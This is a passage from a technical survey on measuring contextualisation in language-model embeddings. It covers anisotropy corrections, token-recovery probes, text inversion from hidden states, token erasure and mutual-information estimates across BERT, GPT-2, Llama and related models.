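The first token has also made "anisotropy" ambiguous. Some recent papers define it as σ₁²/Σσᵢ² for the vectors of one text, the same ratio that defines maximum explainable variance for a single word. Long vectors affect this ratio more than they affect an average cosine. If a text has 100 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to each other, and the first has length 1,000 while the rest have length 1, the average cosine is 0, but one direction accounts for 99.99% of the total squared length.

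Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, show that this is close to what happens in the middle layers of many language models. When they removed the feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in the first layer of Llama 3 8B, the apparent collapse onto one direction disappeared. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* cites a finding that anisotropy peaks in the middle layers of left-to-right models but varies less across layers in encoders such as BERT. It is worth checking which definition of anisotropy a result like this uses before taking it as a baseline for self-similarity.

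### Self-similarity with five coordinates removed

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements before and after removing, at each layer, the five coordinates that contributed most to the similarity of random tokens. Before removal, occurrences of the same word in the upper layers of GPT-2 and XLNet looked no more alike than random tokens. After removal, the baseline similarity of random tokens never exceeded 0.25 in any layer of any model, and self-similarity stayed high in all of them. They conclude that the vectors retain information about a word's identity throughout the network, rather than becoming extremely contextualised in the upper layers.

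The fall in the baseline is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the coordinates that produced it. The similarity between occurrences of the same word didn't fall with it. This result is useful because if those occurrences had resembled each other only in the way that all tokens do, both numbers would have dropped.

Removing coordinates also changed the results for words in the same sentence. With all coordinates included, the trend differed between models, and in BERT these words mostly grew less alike with depth. After five were removed, they grew more alike with depth in every model. BERT's supposedly more nuanced contextualisation looks like a product of one coordinate. These results don't establish how alike the words in a sentence are, though, because each word is compared with a sentence mean that includes it.

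Luo and colleagues ran a similar test, setting one coordinate to zero in BERT and two in RoBERTa. Both models became nearly isotropic, meaning that random tokens no longer pointed in similar directions, and adjusted self-similarity rose. Part of that rise is automatic, because a lower baseline similarity between random tokens raises the maximum possible adjusted score. Self-similarity still decreased with depth. Together, the two replications overturn the claim that a word's occurrences have almost nothing in common in the upper layers, but the milder claim that they become less alike with depth still holds for BERT and RoBERTa.

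### Four corrections

Removing coordinates by hand is crude, and there are several more systematic corrections. Each one changes what counts as similar.

**Subtracting the mean** of all the vectors at a layer from each vector removes whatever is constant and brings the baseline close to 0, so adjusted and normalised self-similarity nearly coincide. It doesn't reduce the variance of any coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates still dominated the cosine in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet after this step. Adler and colleagues centre their data but leave dominant dimensions in their main results, and report that omitting those dimensions improves their predictions.

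Subtracting the mean can add a shared direction instead of removing one if the mean includes the wrong tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the first token averages about 2,560 in one coordinate. In a sample of 100-token texts, first tokens alone add about 26 to the mean of that coordinate. Subtraction then leaves every ordinary token with a value of about −26 there, a large shared value that it did not have before. Analysts should therefore exclude first-position tokens before computing the mean.

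**Standardising** subtracts the mean from each coordinate and divides by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. This corrects for both large means and large variances, but it gives a coordinate that is mostly noise the same weight as an informative one. The result also depends on the model's coordinate axes, so rotating the space first would change it. Extreme tokens are a problem here too, because they shrink the differences between ordinary tokens. In the Llama example, first tokens would raise the standard deviation of the affected coordinate to about 250, and a difference of 0.5 between ordinary tokens would become 0.002.

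In 2018, Mu and Viswanath proposed **removing the top components** from static embeddings. The analyst subtracts the mean, finds the directions of greatest variance and deletes the first few. Unlike standardisation, this can remove a dominant direction that doesn't line up with any one coordinate. It is hard to choose how many to delete. Mu and Viswanath suggested one per hundred coordinates, which would be about seven for BERT. In RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel got better results by deleting only one. In GPT-2's last layer, no number made much difference.

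**Spearman's correlation** replaces each value with its rank within its own vector, then correlates the ranks. It needs no statistics from a wider sample of text. A dominant dimension will still rank first or last in most vectors, but with 768 coordinates, one that always ranks first adds only about 0.004 to the correlation. The drawback is that ranks ignore the size of differences, so a tiny gap between neighbouring values counts as much as a large one.

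Timkey and van Schijndel tested all four against human similarity ratings for 4,577 pairs of words, drawn from 1,894 words. Standardisation did best, improving on raw cosine everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Ranking helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardisation or removing top components. After correction, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, which undermines earlier reports that information about word meaning fades towards the last layers.

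This is good evidence that dominant dimensions hide information about meaning, but weaker evidence about which correction to use for measuring contextualisation. The comparison between the models and ratings of isolated words used each word's average vector over 200 to 500 sentences, and averaging cancels much of what context contributed. A correction that removed all traces of context might therefore score very well.

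Luo and colleagues used the cosine similarity between a word's embeddings in two sentences to decide whether it had the same sense in both. Setting the dominant dimensions to zero raised the best accuracy from 67.5% to 68.4% in BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% in RoBERTa. These gains are small given how drastically this step changes the geometry, and some of them could come from choosing the best layer and threshold on the test examples.

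### How much structure to remove

A low average cosine is a poor target when correcting vectors to make them isotropic. As shown above, the average cosine of random tokens is the squared length of their mean direction, so it measures how far off-centre the directions are but not how they spread around that centre. *IsoScore* (2021) proposes a score that ignores the mean and measures how evenly the variance is distributed. All the contextual models it covers score below 0.18, where 1 is perfectly even, but there is no significant drop from earlier to later layers. The rise in anisotropy with depth is therefore largely a result of measuring it with average cosine.

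Some of the remaining unevenness is structure needed to study words. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that the vectors form isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces, within which they are isotropic. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) tested this by grouping the vectors and subtracting each group's mean. BERT's and RoBERTa's vectors became almost isotropic, but GPT-2's remained far from isotropic, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. The second paper suggests that Cai and colleagues' reliance on cosine similarity may explain the difference.

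Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, show that strict isotropy requires the absence of clusters. This is a serious drawback for measuring contextualisation. In a static layer, all occurrences of a word form a cluster of identical vectors, so subtracting the cluster means would leave only zero vectors. In practice, clusters often group words by part of speech or meaning, so subtracting their means removes part of the variance between word types, which is the numerator of normalised self-similarity. Subtracting a single mean from the whole layer is therefore safer.

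### Deleting what the model uses

A more basic objection to all these corrections is that they reweight the space as the analyst sees fit, and some delete dimensions that several experiments suggest the model needs for accurate prediction. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two dominant dimensions in every layer of BERT, which raised its loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions) from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling two random dimensions had no such effect. Timkey and van Schijndel found smaller effects because they altered one dimension in one layer at a time, and only in the top four layers.

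In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layers of eight larger left-to-right models and found between 4 and 38 coordinates with extreme values for most inputs. Setting them all to zero cut next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B but barely changed it in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. In most of the models, these coordinates make very common next words such as "the" more likely to be predicted, though other coordinates can override this effect.

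Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, trained models further on sentence classification, then classified sentences using only a threshold on the coordinate with the highest variance. GPT-2 lost only about 3% of its accuracy on average, whereas BERT lost 16%. These results show that a dominant dimension can hold useful information, but they come from sentence vectors after extra training, so they are weak evidence about word vectors in the original models.

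However, a coordinate can be essential to a model without helping to distinguish tokens or contexts. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in one layer of Llama 2 7B to zero, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the same activations to their averages instead, accuracy was 68.94%. The model needs these activations, but their small variations barely affect accuracy. Subtracting the mean from a copy of the vectors therefore loses nothing that matters here, and adding the mean back reverses it. Standardisation is also reversible if one keeps the means and standard deviations, unlike ranking or deletion.

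The objection is strongest for coordinates that vary. The coordinates that Macocco and colleagues describe help determine whether a common word comes next, which depends on the preceding text, so deleting them would remove contextual information and make the last layer look more static than it is. Something similar might have happened when Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, although zeroing the dominant ones individually had barely changed the model's predictions. Standardising such coordinates is better than deleting them, because it reduces their weight without removing them.

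Raw cosine similarity is no more neutral than the corrected versions. It weights coordinates by their size, which wasn't chosen to reflect what the model uses. It therefore makes sense to report self-similarity raw, with the mean subtracted, and after standardisation. A trend that appears in all three doesn't depend on the weighting. If it appears in only one, splitting the similarity by coordinate will usually show which dimension is responsible.

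### Baselines in current models

Newer models differ so much that baselines and lists of dominant dimensions don't carry over from one to another. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) covers five model families, including BLOOM and Qwen3. It reports an average cosine above 0.85 between random vectors at mid-depth in every model, but also a dip to 0.57 in the middle of XGLM-4.5B. Where the average exceeds 0.85, adjusted self-similarity cannot reach 0.15.

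*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last tokens of different prompts and finds much lower similarities for some models, around 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and 0.8 for Pythia, with little change across layers. It attributes an earlier report of rising similarity in Llama to comparing tokens from the same prompt, which share context. The random pairs in a self-similarity baseline should come from different texts, as a word's own occurrences do. Feng and colleagues found that word similarity jumps sharply at the second layer of Llama models and then decreases. Massive activations also first appear at that layer in Llama 2 7B, so first-position words could be causing the jump, but Feng and colleagues did not test this.

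Even layer 0 can need correction. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the stored token vectors of six recent models and finds that those of GPT-OSS-120B are about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model.

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found massive activations in 20 of 24 recent models, with peak values ranging from the hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to almost 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B. Model size does not predict the peak, but design affects it. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues added an extra normalisation step after each block of a 7-billion-parameter model, the largest values fell from 3,818 to 520 and the model predicted text slightly better. Two models can therefore have very different baselines for reasons unrelated to how they use context. The dominant dimensions can also differ between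 models with the same architecture, as Kovaleva and colleagues found in two released copies of BERT-base.

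## Recovering the input token from its vector

Every correction to cosine similarity requires someone to decide how much each coordinate should count. In a recovery test, a map is trained to identify the word, so training determines how much each coordinate counts, and even large coordinates can have no effect if they don't help. Brunner and colleagues built such a test for BERT and recovered 93% of tokens from the last layer. Results from later tests on left-to-right models range from perfect recovery to steep losses within the first few layers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the information available to the decoder, the procedure that identifies the token.

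### The test and its results

Let xᵢ be the input vector at position i, which in BERT is the sum of a token vector, a position vector and a segment vector. Let hᵢ be the vector at the same position in a higher layer. The test has four steps:

1. Run a set of texts through the model and store every xᵢ and hᵢ.
2. On some of the texts, train a map g so that g(hᵢ) comes close to xᵢ.
3. On the remaining texts, compute g(hᵢ) and find the nearest vector among the input vectors of the same text.
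4. Count the lookup as correct if it returns xᵢ. The share of correct lookups is the token identifiability rate.

Brunner and colleagues used the smaller, uncased version of BERT and 408 texts from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, each a pair of similarly worded sentences. This gave them 21,723 tokens. In each round of ten-fold cross-validation, they trained on 70% of the texts, used 15% to decide when to stop and tested on the remaining 15%. They kept all tokens from a text in the same set, so each map was tested only on new sentences.

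At each layer, they compared looking up hᵢ directly with looking it up after applying a linear map (a single 768-by-768 matrix) or a small neural network (one hidden layer of 1,000 units). They tried each method with both cosine and Euclidean distance.

Direct lookup worked well up to layer 4 and then declined steadily, but a linear map with cosine lookup still recovered 93% of tokens at layer 12. The gap between these results means that part of the change between layers affects the whole space in a way that doesn't depend on context, so one matrix can undo it for all words.

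The neural network did only slightly better than the linear map when both used cosine. Euclidean distance gave lower recovery rates, and Brunner and colleagues conjecture that BERT stores a word's identity mainly in the direction of its vector. More training text would probably not have closed the gap, because at layer 11 the network with Euclidean distance recovered 80% of tokens when trained on four fifths of the data and 82% when trained on all of it.

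Each linear map was also tested on layers it had not been trained on. The map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. The map trained on layer 12 recovered 94% there and a higher share at almost every earlier layer. This asymmetry makes sense if later layers overwrite some directions and leave others alone. A map trained on layer 12 can use only the directions that survived, which are also present in earlier layers, while a map trained on layer 1 may rely on directions that later layers overwrite.

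Maps trained on layer 11 did much worse on layer 12. Brunner and colleagues suspect that the cause is BERT's second training task, predicting whether one sentence follows another. This task uses only the top-layer vector of a special token at the start of the text, so training on it does nothing to keep the other top-layer vectors from changing.

### Candidates from a single text

The lookup chooses among the tokens of one text, 58 on average according to the paper (although 21,723 tokens in 408 texts gives an average of 53). Random guessing would succeed 1.7% of the time, so a 93% success rate is far above chance. But picking one token out of 58 takes less than 6 bits of information, while picking one out of BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 takes almost 15.

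The candidates are also easy to tell apart, because words with very similar vectors seldom appear in the same text. Suppose a text contains "dog" and "ball", with input vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the map produces (0.95, 0.31) for "dog". The nearest candidate is "dog", with a cosine of 0.95. A search of the whole vocabulary might instead find "puppy" at (0.9, 0.44), with a cosine of 0.99, and get the word wrong. A layer that kept only the rough meaning of each word could therefore still score well when the search is limited to the text.

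In one respect, though, the test is harder than it looks, because the lookup must return the input vector at the same position. Taken literally, this definition counts another copy of the same word as an error. Sentence pairs with similar wording contain many such copies. In one pair from Brunner and colleagues, about a pie business that doesn't fit a company's growth strategy, 31 of the 42 printed tokens occur more than once. A decoder that recovered every word but no information about its position would have to guess between the copies, and would average 26 correct out of 42, or 62%.

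If other examples are similar, a rate of 93% could mean either that the researchers accepted any copy as correct or that the top layer retains information that distinguishes the copies. Knowing which of the two sentences a token came from, even without its exact position, would raise the expected score in this example to 41 out of 42, and BERT's segment vectors supply that information at the input.

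### Could position identify the token?

Because the target xᵢ includes a position vector, a decoder could pick out the right candidate from its position alone. If it does, a high identifiability rate is weak evidence of how contextualised the layer is.

Brunner and colleagues reply that BERT does not rely on position alone to track tokens, because it discards much of its positional information after layer 3 while tokens remain largely identifiable to the last layer. As evidence that positional information is lost, they cite *Open Sesame*, in which Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) trained a simple classifier on each layer of the same BERT model to find the nth token of a sentence. The classifier was almost always right in layers 1 to 3, but from layer 4 on its accuracy fell sharply as n grew.

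This partly answers the objection, but Lin and colleagues tested only the second to ninth tokens of 10- to 30-token sentences, whereas Brunner and colleagues' texts have up to 92 tokens. Every layer also did better than input vectors without the position component, so some positional information remained. A decoder does not need the exact position either. If a vector shows that the token is a noun and lies within three places of position 20, only two or three candidates may be left.

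A different experiment in Brunner and colleagues' appendix provides better evidence, although they do not use it for this purpose. They trained maps to recover a token's neighbours, up to three places away on either side, and succeeded far less often than with the token itself. If position alone explained the main result, neighbours should be about as easy to recover, because a linear map can turn the position vector for place 20 into the one for place 21. Such a map exists because these texts have far fewer positions than the vectors have coordinates. Much of the success with the token itself must therefore come from information about the word.

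It is still unclear how much position contributes to the 93%. To find out, one could train the map to predict the token vector e(x) without the position and segment vectors, and count any copy of the word as correct.

### Searching the whole vocabulary

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) come close to this stricter test in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, using recent models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. For each layer, they train a linear map with a constant term, then use cosine similarity to compare its output with the stored vector of every token in the vocabulary. These models add no position vectors at the input, so a token has the same target vector wherever it appears.

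Recovery was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, rose partway back, and fell again near the end. The middle layers may still store the word, but in a form that a linear map cannot easily read. This explains the later rise more simply than the word being lost from their vectors, since a lost word could come back only through attention to other positions. The very large activations in models such as Gemma 3 may also make the maps harder to train, and repeating the test on standardised vectors would help to check this.

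*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) covers 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. Its probes predict a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") instead of its token. In English, the accuracy of linear probes started between 80% and 100% and fell with depth, most in masked models such as BERT and least in large left-to-right models.

As a control, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probes learned the random labels about as well as the real dictionary forms, so Li and Subramani warn that high accuracy may reflect memorisation. This warning is less serious for word identity than it would be for a property such as past tense, because a probe can only learn an arbitrary label for "walked" if the vectors for "walked" are recognisable in new sentences. The control does show that the probes did not need to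 find anything that "walk" and "walked" have in common.

Their ranking of models conflicts with the one in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025). Wang, Ding and Zou trained linear decoders over the whole vocabulary on the vectors just before the last layer. On news texts, two masked models had token F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.89, while five left-to-right models scored between 0.71 and 0.82. This fits the training objectives, since a masked model has to restore the word at its own position.

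But the ranking depends on the metric. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had the highest token F1 of the seven models on these texts but the lowest BLEU-1, another measure of overlap with the original text. The two studies also use different masked models and targets, and the models' vocabularies differ in size, which affects how hard the task is. Neither study settles which kind of model keeps more information about the input token.

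### Hidden Token Attribution

A token can be recoverable from a vector that mostly reflects other tokens. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much each input contributes with a method they call Hidden Token Attribution. It is based on the gradient ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ, which records how strongly the vector at position j responds to a tiny change in the input at position i. The contribution of input i is the size of this gradient as a share of the total over all inputs:

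cᵢⱼ = |∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ| / Σₖ |∂hⱼ/∂xₖ|.

The share of a token's own input is cⱼⱼ. It falls quickly:

| Layer | Median share of the token's own input | Tokens to which another input contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

If all 58 tokens in a text contributed equally, each would contribute 1.7%, so a token's own input still contributes about six times an equal share in the top layer. These shares depend on text length, because longer texts divide the total among more tokens. In a corpus with an average of 11 tokens per text, the token's own share was slightly higher in every layer.

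In the upper layers, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept more of their own input than determiners, prepositions and conjunctions did. This agrees with Ethayarajh's finding that stopwords have low self-similarity, although the measure used here doesn't compare occurrences of a word.

At layer 12, another input token contributes more to a token's vector than the token itself does in 30% of cases, but the linear map misidentifies only about 7% of tokens. So for at least 23% of tokens, the map recovers the right token even though another one contributes more to the vector.

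### How a small contribution can be enough

The gradient measures how sensitive a vector is to a word, not how well the word can be recovered from the vector. Let w be a number that stands for the word and c one that stands for its context. If a layer computes the vector (0.1w, c), the word's share of the gradient is 0.1/1.1, or 9%, but multiplying the first coordinate by ten recovers w exactly. If the layer computes the single number w + c instead, the word's share rises to 50%, but w can't be recovered, because a value of 3 could come from w = 1 and c = 2 or from w = 2 and c = 1.

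The formula also adds up the sizes of the other tokens' contributions without regard to direction. At layer 12, the median contribution of a token to its own vector is 10.7%. The other 57 tokens share 89.3%, about 1.6% each, so the token's own contribution is 6.8 times as large as an average one. A rough calculation treats the contributions as vectors that add up to hⱼ, and assumes that the other 57 have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other and to the token's own. Their combined length is then only √57, or 7.5, times the length of one. Under these assumptions, the cosine between hⱼ and the token's own part is 0.67, compared with 0.10 for any other token's part, so a nearest-neighbour lookup would easily identify the right token.

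Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, take direction into account. They split the output of each attention step exactly into one part from the token's own incoming vector and another from the other positions, then compare the lengths of the two parts. In BERT, the context makes up 18.8% on average, whereas attention weights alone would suggest 97%. This is mostly because each layer adds the output of attention to the incoming vector, which is much longer.

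Kobayashi and colleagues regard this low figure as consistent with high token identifiability, since BERT mixes in context little by little. The figure is also closer than it looks to the gradient result after one layer, which gives the input token a share of 30.6% and the context 69.4%. If the context's share came from 57 equal contributions at right angles to one another, it would correspond to about 23% when measured their way. Unlike the gradient, their analysis leaves out the small network that follows attention.

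Li and Subramani's results support the same explanation. In the middle layers, probes trained on the output of attention alone identified a word's dictionary form with roughly 20–40% accuracy, compared with 60–90% for those trained on the full vector. Most of the information about the word is in the part of the vector that attention adds to.

The exact percentages from Hidden Token Attribution are open to doubt. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) point out that measures based on squared coordinates weight dominant dimensions heavily. The size of a gradient is such a measure, so BERT's percentages may partly reflect how a single coordinate responds. Ferrando and colleagues use the sum of absolute differences instead. Deleting the tokens that their method ranked as most important changed the model's predictions more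 than deleting those ranked highest by gradient methods. This result is only indirect evidence of how much context a word's vector contains, because it tests which tokens matter for a classification.

*Value Zeroing*, a score from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), does not use gradients. It removes what one token passes on through attention and measures how much the other tokens' vectors change. Like the other methods, it measures influence, so it cannot replace a recovery test.

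### Different texts, different vectors

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that left-to-right models are almost surely injective, meaning that they give any two different texts different vectors at the last token. Every token in such a model is the last token of the text up to that point, so the result applies at every position, and each vector determines its own token and everything before it. The theorem therefore seems to make recovery tests unnecessary for these models.

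The proof has three steps:

1. Take two different texts. The squared distance between their last-token vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn parameters have probability 0 of landing in it.
2. The distance is not zero everywhere, because it is possible to construct parameters that separate the texts. For example, one attention head can attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ.
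3. Training starts from random parameters, and no finite number of ordinary gradient steps can squeeze their distribution into the thin set.

Suppose the toy layer computes w + ac instead of w + c, where w and c are whole numbers from 1 to 4. Two different pairs (w, c) can give the same result only if a is a ratio of small whole numbers, such as 1 or 2/3. There are only a few such ratios, so a randomly drawn value of a will almost certainly not be one of them.

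A transformer can be injective even though some of its operations, such as normalisation, map many vectors to the same result. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains this by distinguishing between kinds of input. Transformers are not invertible if the input can be any vectors, but they are if it must be a sequence of real tokens. There are only finitely many such sequences up to a given length, and they are scattered thinly through the space of possible inputs.

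The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. The last-token vector of Llama 3.1 8B contains 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the vector has at most 2^65,536 possible values. There are more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some texts of that length must share a vector.

In practice, such collisions appear to be very rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any layer of the models they tested. They then took the ten texts with the closest vectors, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and again found none among 343 billion pairs per model. The smallest distance between two vectors in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. The vectors may also grow longer with depth, so this increase does not show that texts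 become easier to distinguish.

### Exact recovery and failed probes

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, which reconstructs a text from the vectors at all its positions in one layer. It starts at the first position, runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces the observed vector, and keeps that token. It then does the same at each later position, placing the candidates after the tokens it has already found. It uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2's vectors, taking 28 seconds per text on average. It also recovered every token with compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

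These results are compatible with the falling accuracy of linear probes because SIPIT solves an easier problem. A layer computes a vector H = f(W, C) from the input token W and the preceding text C. SIPIT is given C and can run the model to compute f, so it only has to find the W that produces the observed H. A linear probe receives only H and must apply the same rule in every context.

In the toy example, let a be 1.001. Every pair of w and c now gives a different result, so the layer is injective and its output determines w. If c is known, subtracting 1.001c gives w. If c is unknown, a decoder must map 3.001 to w = 2 and 3.002 to w = 1. No linear rule can recover w for every pair, and a measurement error of 0.001 would be enough to confuse these two values.

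Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This is correct for the models their theorem covers, leaving aside the limits of computer arithmetic. The mutual information between word and vector would then equal the word's entropy at every layer. But injectivity is of little use for comparing how contextualised different layers are, because it holds at every layer, even in an untrained model with random parameters.

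Li and Subramani found that probe accuracy for dictionary forms was highest early in training and tended to decline afterwards in two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The theorem implies that the models remained injective throughout, so the change was in how easily a simple probe could read the word. This also differs between layers. A recovery rate therefore means little without a description of the decoder.

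A decoder with access to the model can still fail to recover the input because its search is imperfect. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed ten-token texts from GPT-2's last layer. They gradually adjusted an input vector until the model's output matched the observed one, and only then chose a token. They recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly, and 97.5% when they considered more candidate tokens around the final vector. Most of the original failures were therefore near misses in the search.

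### Token erasure

Average recovery rates can hide large differences between tokens. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe predicted the current token, the next token or one of the previous three from the whole vocabulary. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth in Llama 2. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", it fell sharply in the early layers, and probes could no longer recover either "Wars" or the preceding "Star" from the vector at "Wars".

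The last tokens of multi-token words behaved the same way. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has much to do with the word's meaning. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model combines the tokens into a representation of the whole word at the last position and overwrites the individual tokens as it does so, an effect they call token erasure.

The drop in accuracy at the last token of names probably didn't happen because the probes had seen too few names in training. Accuracy dropped much less at the first and middle tokens of the same names, which should have been just as unfamiliar. Feucht and colleagues also checked how often the test sequences occurred in the training text, and found similar rates for names and other sequences.

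The evidence that erasure marks the formation of whole words is weaker. A test of this idea used the drop in probe accuracy to divide Wikipedia articles into units. In Llama 2, 44.9% of the multi-token units were words or names, but in Llama 3 only 5% were, and in both models the method missed nearly all the words and names in the text. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, so more words are single tokens, and many of the units extracted from Llama 3 were longer phrases.

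Erasure removes only the token's linear trace, the part that a single matrix can extract in every context. The information is still there, since SIPIT recovered complete texts from Llama 3.1 8B, including any words made of several tokens.

A word like "dog" is a single token, but "northeastern" is split into several, the last of which is "astern". Even if "astern" has been erased from the vector at its position, so that no probe can recover it, the vector may still identify "northeastern". Counting that as a lost word would overstate how far the vector has departed from a fixed meaning. A study that includes multi-token words should therefore test recovery of the whole word as well as its last token, and report single-token words separately.

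## Estimating mutual information between vector and word

The result of a recovery test depends on the decoder. Mutual information avoids this in principle, because I(W; H) includes all the information the vector carries about the word, however hard it is to extract. Voita and colleagues estimated it for three models with different training objectives, and found that a masked language model first loses information about the input word and then regains it in the layers near the top. To make this estimate, they replaced each vector with the number of its cluster, which limits what their curves can show.

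### From vectors to a table of counts

Mutual information between two discrete variables can be estimated by counting how often each pair of values occurs. Counting fails with raw vectors because almost every occurrence of a word has its own vector. Each vector would be counted only once and would identify its word with certainty, so the estimate would equal Ent(W) at every layer of every model.

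Researchers therefore group similar vectors before counting. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), a study of small networks, divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal intervals. Its layers had at most 12 neurons. Voita and colleagues worked with vectors of 512 numbers, for which even two intervals per number would give 2^512 cells, and nearly every vector would again be alone in its cell. They used clustering instead:

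1. Take the 1,000 most frequent tokens and collect the vectors of 5 million of their occurrences at each layer.
2. Divide each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters with k-means, which looks for cluster centres that minimise the squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre.
3. Replace each vector H with the number of its cluster, K.
4. Count how often each token falls into each cluster, and compute I(W; K) from the table.

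They used mini-batch k-means, which updates the cluster centres from small samples of vectors. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, applied the same method to recurrent networks (an older architecture) and report a batch size of 100.

A table with two words and three clusters is small enough to work through by hand:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
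| "dog" | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| "wolf" | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The words are equally frequent, so Ent(W) is 1 bit. Clusters 1 and 3 identify the word. Cluster 2 contains 20% of the occurrences and leaves the full bit of uncertainty, so

Ent(W | K) = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and I(W; K) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits.

If a coarser clustering merges clusters 2 and 3, the merged cluster has 10 dogs and 50 wolves, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty for 60% of the occurrences. The estimate drops to 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits, although the vectors are the same. Since K depends only on H, I(W; K) can never exceed I(W; H), and the size of the gap depends on the clustering.

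### Three training objectives

Voita and colleagues trained three six-layer transformers on the same text from the same initial parameters: a left-to-right language model, a masked language model and a translation model. For the translation model, they analysed only the part that reads the source sentence.

In the left-to-right model, information about the input token fell steadily from layer to layer. It also fell in the translation model, but less sharply. In the masked model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. These patterns held for two language pairs, several amounts of training data and different random initialisations.

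The training objectives plausibly explain these results. Only the masked model has to output the token at the vector's own position, and the translation model, unlike the left-to-right one, has to preserve the exact identity of its input words. Voita and colleagues divide the masked model's processing into two stages, context encoding and token reconstruction.

For the masked model, this first measurement used unaltered text, in which the input token is also the correct output. To separate the two, Voita and colleagues then looked only at tokens they had replaced with random ones. Information about the random input token fell with depth, while information about the original token, which the model had to restore, rose. In the left-to-right model, information about the current token fell with depth and information about the next token rose.

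This second measurement suggests that the top layers predict the token that belongs in a position rather than retrieve the one in the input. In ordinary, unaltered text the two are the same, so the recovery there may also reflect prediction.

### A check with nearest neighbours

Because mutual information is hard to estimate, Voita and colleagues also tested how often a model confuses similar words. They chose words at random from the 5,000 most frequent and collected 1,000 occurrences of each. For each word, they added 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar input vectors, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". They measured the share of each occurrence's nearest neighbours that were the same word. Random neighbours would match about 10% of the time.

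The curves closely resembled those for mutual information, including the recovery in the masked model. This check doesn't use the 10,000 clusters or the table of counts, so the pattern doesn't depend on their details. But both methods depend on which vectors lie close together, so their agreement doesn't show whether a word that has become hard to find by distance is also hard to find by other means.

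The same approach gave some evidence about context. In the masked model, vectors close to each other became more likely to share neighbouring words up to the second layer and less likely after it. In the left-to-right model, information about the previous token decreased through the layers while information about the next one increased.

The mutual information curves cover only very frequent tokens, and rarer ones may behave differently. When Voita and colleagues measured how much vectors change between adjacent layers, frequent tokens changed more than rare ones in the left-to-right and translation models. In the masked model, the stage that restores the token seemed to need larger changes for rare tokens.

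### How a position can regain information

The recovery seems to contradict the data-processing inequality, the theorem that a variable Y computed from X alone cannot contain more information about W than X does.

However, the theorem applies to whole layers. Layer 5 of a transformer is a function of all the vectors in layer 4, so layer 5 as a whole cannot contain more information about a word than all of layer 4 does. The vector at a single position can, however, gain information that was already present at another position, because it is a function of the vectors at many positions.

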